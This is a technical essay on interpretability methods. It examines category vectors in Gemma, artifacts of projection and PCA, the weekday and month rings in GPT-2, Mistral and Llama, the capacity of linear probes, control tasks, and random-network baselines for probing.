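In the last control, Park and colleagues broke the nesting by estimating each category's vector from its own random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so a child's sample could include words missing from its parent's. The cosine stayed close to zero with the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

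The algebra of random vectors explains this change. A parent vector estimated from 0.7n words has squared length d/(0.7n), but its expected dot product with the child's estimate is still d/n, which is smaller. The parent's expected dot product with the child-minus-parent difference is therefore negative, and for a child with half as many words as its parent, the cosine between them is about −0.24. The real categories don't show this effect because their words have something in common, so different samples of animal words have similar averages.

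This is good evidence that the words in a WordNet category share a common component, but weaker evidence for exact orthogonality. If a parent category's words are divided among its children, the size-weighted mean of the children's average vectors equals the parent's average vector. The dot products parent·(child − parent) must therefore have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are. Only differences in these products between children could be evidence against the theory.

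Park replied that the theory predicts more than a simplex, because words from each subdivision should also gather at its corner. In practice they were somewhat dispersed. The published plot does not test this stronger claim, because its axes were computed using all the words. Another reader repeated the analysis with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of a simplex may therefore be informative even though its existence is not.

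In an April 2025 conference talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) still presented vectors, polytopes (the class of shapes that includes simplices) and orthogonality as their three results, but they now presented the shuffled controls as well.

### Tests that random vectors fail

The best test in the dispute uses held-out words. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the remaining 30 per cent onto it, on a scale where a typical member scores 1. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

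A fully orthogonal vocabulary would fail this test. If we estimate the blegg vector from a and b alone, its dot product with c is zero, so the vector can't identify c as a blegg. Gemma's held-out words pass the test, so whitening did not make its vocabulary fully orthogonal, as in the six-token case.

Testing for overlap where the theory predicts it also helps, because chance alone produces orthogonality. The vectors for mammal and bird should have a clearly positive cosine, since they share the animal component. Park and colleagues found that cosines between the real category vectors followed distances in WordNet, including between siblings such as mammal and bird. In the shuffled data, parents and children still overlapped because they shared words, but siblings were nearly orthogonal.

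| Measurement | Shuffled vectors | Real vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A few category vectors form a simplex | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine of parent with child − parent, all words used | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70% samples | Around −0.2 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between siblings | Near 0 | Clearly positive |
| Score of held-out words on their category's vector | Near 0 | Near 1 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish Gemma from random data, but the other three can.

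Effect sizes need the same kind of comparison. Park and colleagues added a plant⇒animal vector of length 1 to the final activation and found that the log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. But they had estimated the vector from all the words, including those they scored, and two random sets of 150 words each would produce a shift of about 5.2 in the same way. The individual changes for mammal and reptile pairs also had a standard deviation of 1.2, close to the 1.4 expected for random word pairs in any whitened direction. The useful comparison would be with held-out words or with random categories of the same size.

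A theory can also predict structure that random vectors would not be expected to show. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, each extra step between two words reduces a normalised measure of co-occurrence by a factor of about 3.4. They prove that if this measure depends only on distance in the tree, the main directions of variation among word vectors separate the largest branches first, such as animals from plants, and then smaller ones, such as birds from fish and trees from flowers.

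Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec, which learns directly from co-occurrence, and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but requires neither exactly orthogonal concept directions nor a mechanism specific to hierarchies. This seems the best reading of the dispute so far, because it explains why held-out words and siblings pass their tests without treating every near-right angle as meaningful.

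The positive results cover only part of what interpretability researchers want to know. The method needs concepts that single tokens can express, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. A word pair can also fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the unembedding vectors, which works only for the final layer. They leave open which inner product, if any, would make angles meaningful in earlier layers.

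## What flat plots of activations can and cannot show

The category plots in the dispute over simplices showed only two or three coordinates of 2,048-dimensional vectors. Most plots of activations are like this, and what they show depends heavily on the choice of axes. If we choose two axes at random in a d-dimensional space, the plot keeps on average 2/d of the squared distance between two points, or 0.05 per cent when d is 4,096. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart in activation space as they are in the plot, and points that overlap in the plot may be far apart.

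### Random axes hide structure

Suppose 2,000 points form two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction and the cluster centres ten standard deviations apart along one axis. A histogram along that axis has two separate peaks. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the axis, so the gap along it is only about 0.16 standard deviations and the peaks merge into one bell curve. Even a gap of three standard deviations would require a cosine of 0.3, which random directions essentially never reach.

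Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a general version of this in 1984. If the data are fixed and the direction is drawn at random, the projection of a point x is close to a draw from a bell curve with variance |x|²/d, and the projections of two points have a correlation equal to the points' cosine similarity. When the points have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal, their projections therefore behave like independent draws from a single bell curve, however the points are arranged. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains the result in these terms, and *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extends it to projections onto more than one dimension, such as flat plots.

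A featureless cloud in a random projection is therefore no evidence that the activations lack structure. Real activations only partly meet the theorem's conditions. With an effective dimension of 10, typical cosines are around 0.3, and a random projection can show more structure than the theorem implies.

### A search can find almost any shape in noise

In statistics, projection pursuit is the search for directions that give an interesting view of the data. It can find the two clusters above, but it can also show apparent clusters in data that has none.

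Take 100 points of pure Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions and choose a target position tᵢ for each. We want a direction θ of length 1 with θ·xᵢ = tᵢ for every point. Because the points are nearly orthogonal and each has a squared length of about 4,096, the vector

θ = (t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + t₁₀₀x₁₀₀) / 4,096

comes close to every target, and a small correction makes it exact. If half the targets are +5 and half are −5, the length of θ is about 50/64 = 0.78. Adding a vector perpendicular to all 100 points brings the length up to 1 without moving any of them. The plot now has two tight clusters ten standard deviations apart, and we could have put any point in either one.

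Bickel, Kur and Nadler proved in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (2018) that if d/n grows without limit, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of points, then for any distribution with mean zero, there are directions along which the distribution of the projected data comes arbitrarily close to it. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) restates this theorem. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco for two-dimensional projections. When d is at least n − 1, for any arrangement of n points in the plane, some projection of the data matches it, apart from shifting, stretching or shearing.

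More data limits how much false structure a search over directions can find. With ten times as many points as dimensions, unit-variance Gaussian noise has no direction with a standard deviation much above 1.3, so clusters ten standard deviations apart cannot appear. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) studies the intermediate case, where the numbers of points and dimensions grow in proportion.

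Interpretability plots often have far fewer points than dimensions. For example, seven weekday averages in a model of width 768 can be projected onto a ring in calendar order or in alphabetical order. A ring in calendar order is informative only if the method for choosing the axes did not use that order.

### Principal components turn smooth change into waves

The usual way to choose the axes of a flat plot is principal component analysis, or PCA. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to those before it. In the example with 2,000 points, PCA finds the clusters easily because the variance along the axis that separates them is 26, while no direction in the noise has a variance above about 6.

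We can also compute PCA from the table of dot products between all pairs of centred points. If u is a unit eigenvector of this table with eigenvalue λ, the points' coordinates along the matching component are the entries of √λ u. Two data sets with the same table therefore give the same plot, even if different processes produced them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied this to a random walk, a path on which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In high dimensions the steps are nearly orthogonal to each other. The dot product of two positions is then proportional to the number of steps they share, so position 30 and position 50 share 30 steps. This makes the table nearly the same for every random walk. After centring, its eigenvectors are waves. On component k, the position at step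 t of an n-step walk is

a constant × cos(πkt/n)/k

and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component has 61 per cent and the second 15 per cent, although the walk has no preferred direction. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. A reader might infer that the process reversed course halfway, when every step was independent of the last. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the predicted curves.

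Like a network's weights during training, the residual stream is a running total. A PCA plot of one token's path through the layers would show a smooth arc even if each layer added an unrelated vector of about the same length.

Smooth data can produce waves without any random walk. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's demonstration of this, which Shinn called phantom oscillations. Shinn applied PCA to brief, smooth signals that were shifted in time or space, and got oscillating components. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains how time shifts do this. Suppose every neuron responds with the same single bump z(t), but a little earlier or later than the others. A neuron shifted by τ has the response

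z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

The leading component is the bump, and the next resembles its slope z′, which is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls. This makes the plot show an oscillation even though no neuron oscillates.

### The circles of weekdays and months

The best-known shapes in language models are the rings for days of the week and months of the year reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each dictionary vector it uses, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar vectors instead of combining two perpendicular ones. Engels and colleagues therefore took the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations and grouped them into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only its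 vectors and plotted the results with PCA.

One cluster showed the days of the week in a ring in calendar order, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B, a newer open model. The rings usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first mostly measured how strongly the cluster was active.

If the days of the week were arranged randomly around a ring, the chance of getting calendar order would be 1 in 360. Seven days have 7! = 5,040 orders, but each ring can start at any of the seven days and run in either direction, which leaves 5,040/14 = 360 different rings. Twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 different rings, so the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Engels and colleagues scored up to four pairs of components per cluster, and choosing the best of four raises these chances to about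 1 in 90 for the days and 1 in 5 million for the months. Random order is still not a plausible explanation for the months. The result for the days is convincing mainly because it recurs in other models.

The ring is also not an artefact of choosing a plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each weekday in three models and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages, measuring distances in the full space. For every ring they fitted, this route visited the days in calendar order.

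### Why a ring does not require arithmetic

A ring in the correct order suggests that the model adds days by moving around it, like the hand of a clock. But a ring appears whenever similarity falls with distance around the cycle. Suppose every weekday vector has length 1, and its dot product with another weekday is 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.3 if they are two apart and 0.2 if they are three apart. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sine and cosine waves. For waves that go around k times a week, the eigenvalue is

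λₖ = 1 + 2(0.5) cos(2πk/7) + 2(0.3) cos(4πk/7) + 2(0.2) cos(6πk/7)

Centring removes k = 0. Each remaining value of k has one sine and one cosine with equal eigenvalues, and plotting the sine against the cosine gives seven evenly spaced points on a circle.

| k | Share of variance | Order around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 24% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
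| 3 | 19% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

PCA puts the calendar ring first because neighbouring days are the most similar. The other two rings are equally real features of the same seven points, but researchers are unlikely to publish plots of them.

Ordinary text provides similarities of this kind. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics form circles, and their predicted curves matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of a large language model. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions, because many other words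 also vary with the time of year and so preserve the order of the months. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in their word-compression network.

For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same theory predicts waves much like those of the random walk, so the curve of years in GPT-2 does not show that the model represents 1999 as next to 1900.

The rings are real in the sense that the network learned them from its training data. But learning which months appear together does not require being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 has rings for both days and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Random guessing would get 7 and 12 right on average.

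### Interventions on the ring

Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. To test whether it used the ring to solve them, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the weekday token and checked whether the answer changed to match.

They trained a linear map from the activations to positions on a circle. With 49 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, such a map could fit almost any arrangement, so they restricted it to the top five principal components. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

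They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. At layer 8, the logit of the new answer ended up 2.58 above that of the original answer on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. The plane found by the SAE, which nobody had fitted to these problems, gave a difference of 2.01. When they reused both layer-8 maps at layer 6, the one from the SAE plane gave 2.32 and the other had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane was not an artefact of fitting.

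The experiment shows that later layers use the plane to determine which day the prompt mentions, but not how they add two days to it. A network could treat the position in the plane as a label for Monday, look up that day's number and do ordinary addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B does something very close to this. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They identified a small subspace of the activation that holds one quantity, copied its contents from one prompt to another, and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

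At the last token of the prompt, the MLP in layer 18 combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Copying the starting month works more than 95 per cent of the time just before this MLP, and about 80 percentage points less often just after it. At that point the subspace for the answer already determines the output, but no ring of answers appears at that token until layers 22 to 25.

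Copying between different tasks provides the strongest evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is September, whereas a ring with twelve positions would represent both sums identically. The copied sums also help explain the model's mistakes. In 63 per cent of the tests on month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model had computed the right sum but failed to convert it into the correct month.

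The model does use circles to add, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. In layer 18, most of the MLP's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86 per cent.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the token that names the day. The ring at that token can supply the day to the model, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere in another form. The newer experiments undermine the claim that the calendar ring is the basic unit of the computation, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model Feucht and colleagues tested.

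### A ring or seven separate points

Plots of the weekday ring often include a smooth curve interpolated through the seven points. Drawing the curve doesn't show whether the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues later steered activations along a fitted curve, and the output changed smoothly.

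Gupta and colleagues tested whether the time of day shifts a weekday's activation around the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, using 22 clock times with each weekday. It did, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The plane of the ring contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours, so a plot of that plane would hide nearly everything the activation contains about the time.

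They then checked whether the small shift had any effect. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Only steering at layers near the output gave the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the ring instead of along the curve between them.

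In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were so widely scattered across the plane that they seemed to fill the gaps between weekdays. Most of this scatter came from contexts that moved the whole ring sideways. To remove that shift, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

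There is a strong case that the weekday ring is seven states arranged in a circle. The same may not be true of other curves, because there are only seven weekdays to represent. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuous quantity such as colour next.

### How common such shapes are

In its simplest form, the superposition hypothesis treats overlap between features as noise. The position of each feature vector doesn't matter as long as the overlaps are small, so swapping the Tuesday and Saturday vectors would make no difference. In 2024, some interpretability researchers argued that ordered rings therefore fall outside the hypothesis, and that a list of features and their meanings leaves out structure that the model probably uses. They expected that many similar shapes remained undiscovered.

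Others worried about a streetlight effect, in which people find things only where they already know to look. Researchers knew that small networks trained on modular addition use circles, so they were primed to notice circles. Two-dimensional plots also favour shapes recognisable in two dimensions.

The researchers who found the rings replied that most clusters had not looked interesting. They had inspected 500 plots from GPT-2 and about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, where only the days and months stood out. Another reply was that the dot products between feature vectors determine their whole arrangement except for a rotation, so if superposition allows features to be correlated, it already allows rings.

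That second reply seems right, but it leaves open which correlations to expect. Karkada and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their theory predicts curves wherever the words for a concept have a natural order or distance, as dates and places do. This could explain why researchers keep finding curves for such concepts while most clusters show nothing obvious. Gupta and colleagues list further examples, including helices for numbers and curved surfaces that represent a model's beliefs. In 2025 Alexander Modell and colleagues proposed a formal account of how the shape of such a manifold relates to the concept it represents.

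Researchers may still be finding only the shapes they already know to look for. Engels and colleagues also ranked the GPT-2 clusters automatically, by how poorly each one splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts. The clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The other 25 clusters in the top 28 may contain shapes that nobody has recognised, or they may score highly for reasons other than meaningful geometry. Engels and colleagues write that they do not know whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters or whether few such features exist.

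## Why linear probes succeed so easily

Training a linear probe is also a search over directions, so, like projection pursuit, it can separate groups of points whose labels mean nothing.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

The boundary where a linear probe's output crosses its threshold is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways of sorting N points into two classes that some hyperplane can separate. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, state the result for hyperplanes through the origin. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number is

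C(N, d) = 2 × [B(N − 1, 0) + B(N − 1, 1) + … + B(N − 1, d − 1)]

where B(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A probe with an adjustable threshold counts as having one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, this makes d equal to 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

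We can derive the formula by adding points one at a time. If a hyperplane separates a labelling of N points, at least one label for a new point keeps the classes separable. Both labels work if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so both labels work for C(N, d − 1) of the labellings. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum above.

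When N is at most d, the count is 2ᴺ, or every possible labelling. When N = 2d, it is exactly half of all labellings. In high dimensions, the fraction falls abruptly around N = 2d. At d = 4,096, a linear probe can fit all but about five labellings in a million with 7,800 points, but only about five in a million with 8,600.

A data set of 200 labelled activations is far below this threshold, so some hyperplane separates the classes perfectly even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the network represents the property being probed.

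Häberle and Bölcskei call generalisation ambiguous when hyperplanes that classify every training point the same way can classify a new point differently. Cover's count also gives the probability of this. For large d, it is 1 up to 2d training points and 1/(N/d − 1) beyond that, so it is still one half at 3d points and one ninth at 10d. The separability of the training data alone therefore does not determine the new point's label, though a trained probe may still classify it correctly, because training picks one particular hyperplane and may pick a good one.

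### Data with few intrinsic dimensions

Activations may not be in general position, since they can lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space. Häberle and Bölcskei extended Cover's threshold to such data, proving that at least half of all labellings remain linearly separable when the number of points is no more than twice the smallest number of dimensions that any non-negligible part of the data spans.

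Data can span many more dimensions than their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a point can move within the data. A circle around the origin has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans two dimensions, so its threshold is four points. A curve that bends through all 4,096 dimensions also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its threshold is 8,192 points, the same as for unstructured data. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes arbitrary labels harder to fit only if the data also lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

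Linear representation would produce flat pieces of this kind. Activations that all have the same 50 active features span only 50 dimensions, so their threshold is 100 points. But different texts activate different features, and a linear probe can fit more labellings of a sample that covers several combinations of features.

These results do not depend on scale. If we shrink one coordinate to a thousandth of its size, hyperplanes can still separate exactly the same labellings. Real activations usually have a little variance in every direction, so a low effective dimension does not prevent hyperplanes from separating arbitrary labels. But it does affect some of the probes that researchers train.

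### Nine standard deviations from pure noise

Suppose a researcher has 100 activations labelled "honest" and 100 labelled "deceptive", but each activation is 4,096 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to its label. The simplest probe takes the difference between the two class means as its direction.

With n examples per class, each coordinate of a class mean has variance 1/n. Each coordinate of the difference then has variance 2/n, and adding up d squared coordinates gives an average squared length of 2d/n. The length of the difference is therefore about

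√(2d/n) = √(8,192/100) = 9.05

If we project the training data onto this direction, the two class averages are 9.05 apart. The standard deviation within each class is about 1, because the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies every training example correctly.

The gap arises because each training example helped to set the direction. An activation makes up 1/100 of its own class mean, and its dot product with itself is about 4,096, so it contributes about 41 to its own score. Dividing by the length of the direction gives 4.5, which is half the gap. Held-out examples did not help to set the direction, so for 100 new examples per class the gap is 0 ± 0.14 and the accuracy is 50 per cent ± 3.5 points.

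When the variances are unequal, the noise in the class means lies mostly along the directions where the data vary most. This makes the difference between the means longer, but the data also vary more along that difference. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes. The squared length of the difference averages 2(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n, and the variance of the data along it is about (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d). The false gap is therefore about √(2PR/n) standard deviations, where PR is the participation ratio.

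| Examples per class | 4,096 effective dimensions | 500 effective dimensions | 50 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A low effective dimension therefore protects a difference-of-means probe from most of this illusion. It protects logistic regression less, because logistic regression can put large weights on directions where the data hardly vary. Without a penalty on those weights, logistic regression will fit 200 arbitrary labels in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, whatever the effective dimension.

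A probe trained on a small sample can also miss a real difference. Suppose two classes differ by two standard deviations along one of 4,096 independent directions. A probe using exactly that direction would classify 84 per cent of new examples correctly. If the true gap is Δ standard deviations, a difference-of-means probe trained on n examples per class in d dimensions has a held-out gap of about Δ²/√(Δ² + 2d/n). With 100 examples per class, this is 0.43, or about 59 per cent accuracy. The training gap is 9.3, hardly more than the 9.05 that noise alone would produce. With 10,000 examples per class, held-out accuracy rises to 82 per cent. A weak held-out result from a few hundred examples is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

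### Control tasks

High accuracy on held-out data rules out chance separation, as long as nobody also used that data to choose the layer or the prompt. It also shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but the probe may have computed the property from simpler information, such as which word is at that position.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Most test words also occur in the training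 text, so memorising works on held-out sentences too. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

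All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have done so almost entirely by memorising words. This became a standard argument for linear probes. But the linear probe still got 71 per cent of the arbitrary labels right, with 45 parts of speech to choose from.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

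*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this control task. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solver only has to memorise each word's label. The control may therefore be much easier than the task it is meant to match. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations. A probe scores worse on this measure if it needs a lot of complexity or data to reach its accuracy. Unlike selectivity, the measure does not depend on tuning the probe's settings.

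Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to what a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their average margin in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

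Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This version is much weaker if no input appears in both the training and test data, because no probe can then beat chance on the held-out control labels, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs across both datasets, such as a word or a position.

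### Why random networks are readable

Control tasks do not test whether the network had to learn anything to make the property linearly readable. Even a network with random weights can do this for many properties that are not linearly readable in its input.

The square from Cover's formula is a small example. Let its corners be (a, b), with a and b each equal to 1 or −1, and let the property be whether a and b have the same sign. This is one of the two labellings that no line can separate. But two ReLUs are enough to make it linear:

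ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) = |a + b|

The sum is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. The ReLUs don't have to be chosen carefully, because a wide layer of ReLUs with random weights puts the four corners in general position in many dimensions, where a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2007 that a weighted sum of enough random non-linear features can approximate a wide class of smooth functions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a short proof. Suppose the property equals an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with d random features can estimate this average from a sample, much as a poll of d people estimates a national average. The expected squared error is at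 most

K²R²/d

where K is the largest size a feature can have, and R measures how large the weights must be. R is larger for properties that change abruptly as the input changes. If K is 1 and R is 3, then 900 random features bring the expected squared error down to 0.01.

A probe on a random network can also succeed on held-out data, so that success doesn't show that the network learned the property. The probe has found real information about the input, which the random network preserved and rearranged without any training.

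### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues compare two kinds of network that probing cannot distinguish. In one, a few properties of the input account for most of the activations' behavior. In the other, a probe can still recover those properties, but they make up a small part of a much larger non-linear representation.

They call the first kind a linear world model. Let z be the list of properties, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. The activation is

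x = Wz + μ + ε

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is the mean activation, and ε is everything that is linearly unrelated to z. The network is a linear world model of z, with residual level σ², if the total variance of ε is at most σ² times the total variance of Wz. When σ² is small, most of the variance is linear in the chosen properties. This definition is much stricter than linear accessibility, and it depends on which properties the researcher puts in z.

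An ordinary probe predicts the properties z from x. Its score, the forward R², is the share of the variance in z that the probe explains. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests.

Reverse predictivity instead predicts the activations from the properties and measures how much of the activations' variance the properties explain. Suppose the activation consists of two properties, each with variance 1, plus 1,000 unrelated coordinates, each with variance 0.1. The forward R² is 1 because a probe can copy the first two coordinates. The reverse R² is 2/(2 + 100), or about 0.02. No set of r independent properties can explain more variance than the top r principal components contain, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse R² as a share of this upper limit.

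Spectral concentration measures how well the properties account for the largest principal components. It is the average share of variance in the top r components, after rescaling them to equal variance, that a linear function of the properties explains.

The remaining test is transfer. A probe trained under one set of conditions should still work under another if the properties are the same.

The tests were checked on simulated inputs with two underlying properties. A fixed set of 256 random waves scrambled the two values, and a two-layer ReLU network processed the result. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to make the two values linearly readable. The random networks reached a forward R² of about 1 once they were around 100 units wide. The results at a width of 1,024 were as follows.

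| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer to the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reverse R² separates the three networks most clearly. The other two tests worked well for narrow networks, but at this width the random network had closed most of the gap. Weight decay helps because reading a property from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so penalising large weights favours networks that give the property more variance.

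### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on generated cartoon scenes, which let them control the true properties exactly. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and they probed for the horizontal and depth position of each figure, or twelve numbers per scene. They rendered every layout in two visual styles, underwater and Wild West. The main model was a version of DINOv3 with a width of 768, which Meta trained without labels. The table averages over both styles and includes results for probes on the raw pixels, from the paper's appendix.

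| Measure | Pretrained DINOv3 | Same network, random weights | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | not tested |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | not tested |

The model's forward R² of 0.91 is weaker evidence that it represents position than it would normally be, because a random network reaches 0.66 and a linear probe on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels does better than both. The random network's score also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. A fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowers the score to 0.33, because the random network's activations have much less variance and the penalty therefore affects them more.

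The researchers conclude that pretrained models have far more structure than a random network but fall well short of a linear world model. On these scenes, each of the six pretrained transformers had a reverse R² 0.15 to 0.24 higher than its random version. The result was similar for photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, where the attributes reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling in pretrained models and 7 to 11 per cent in random ones.

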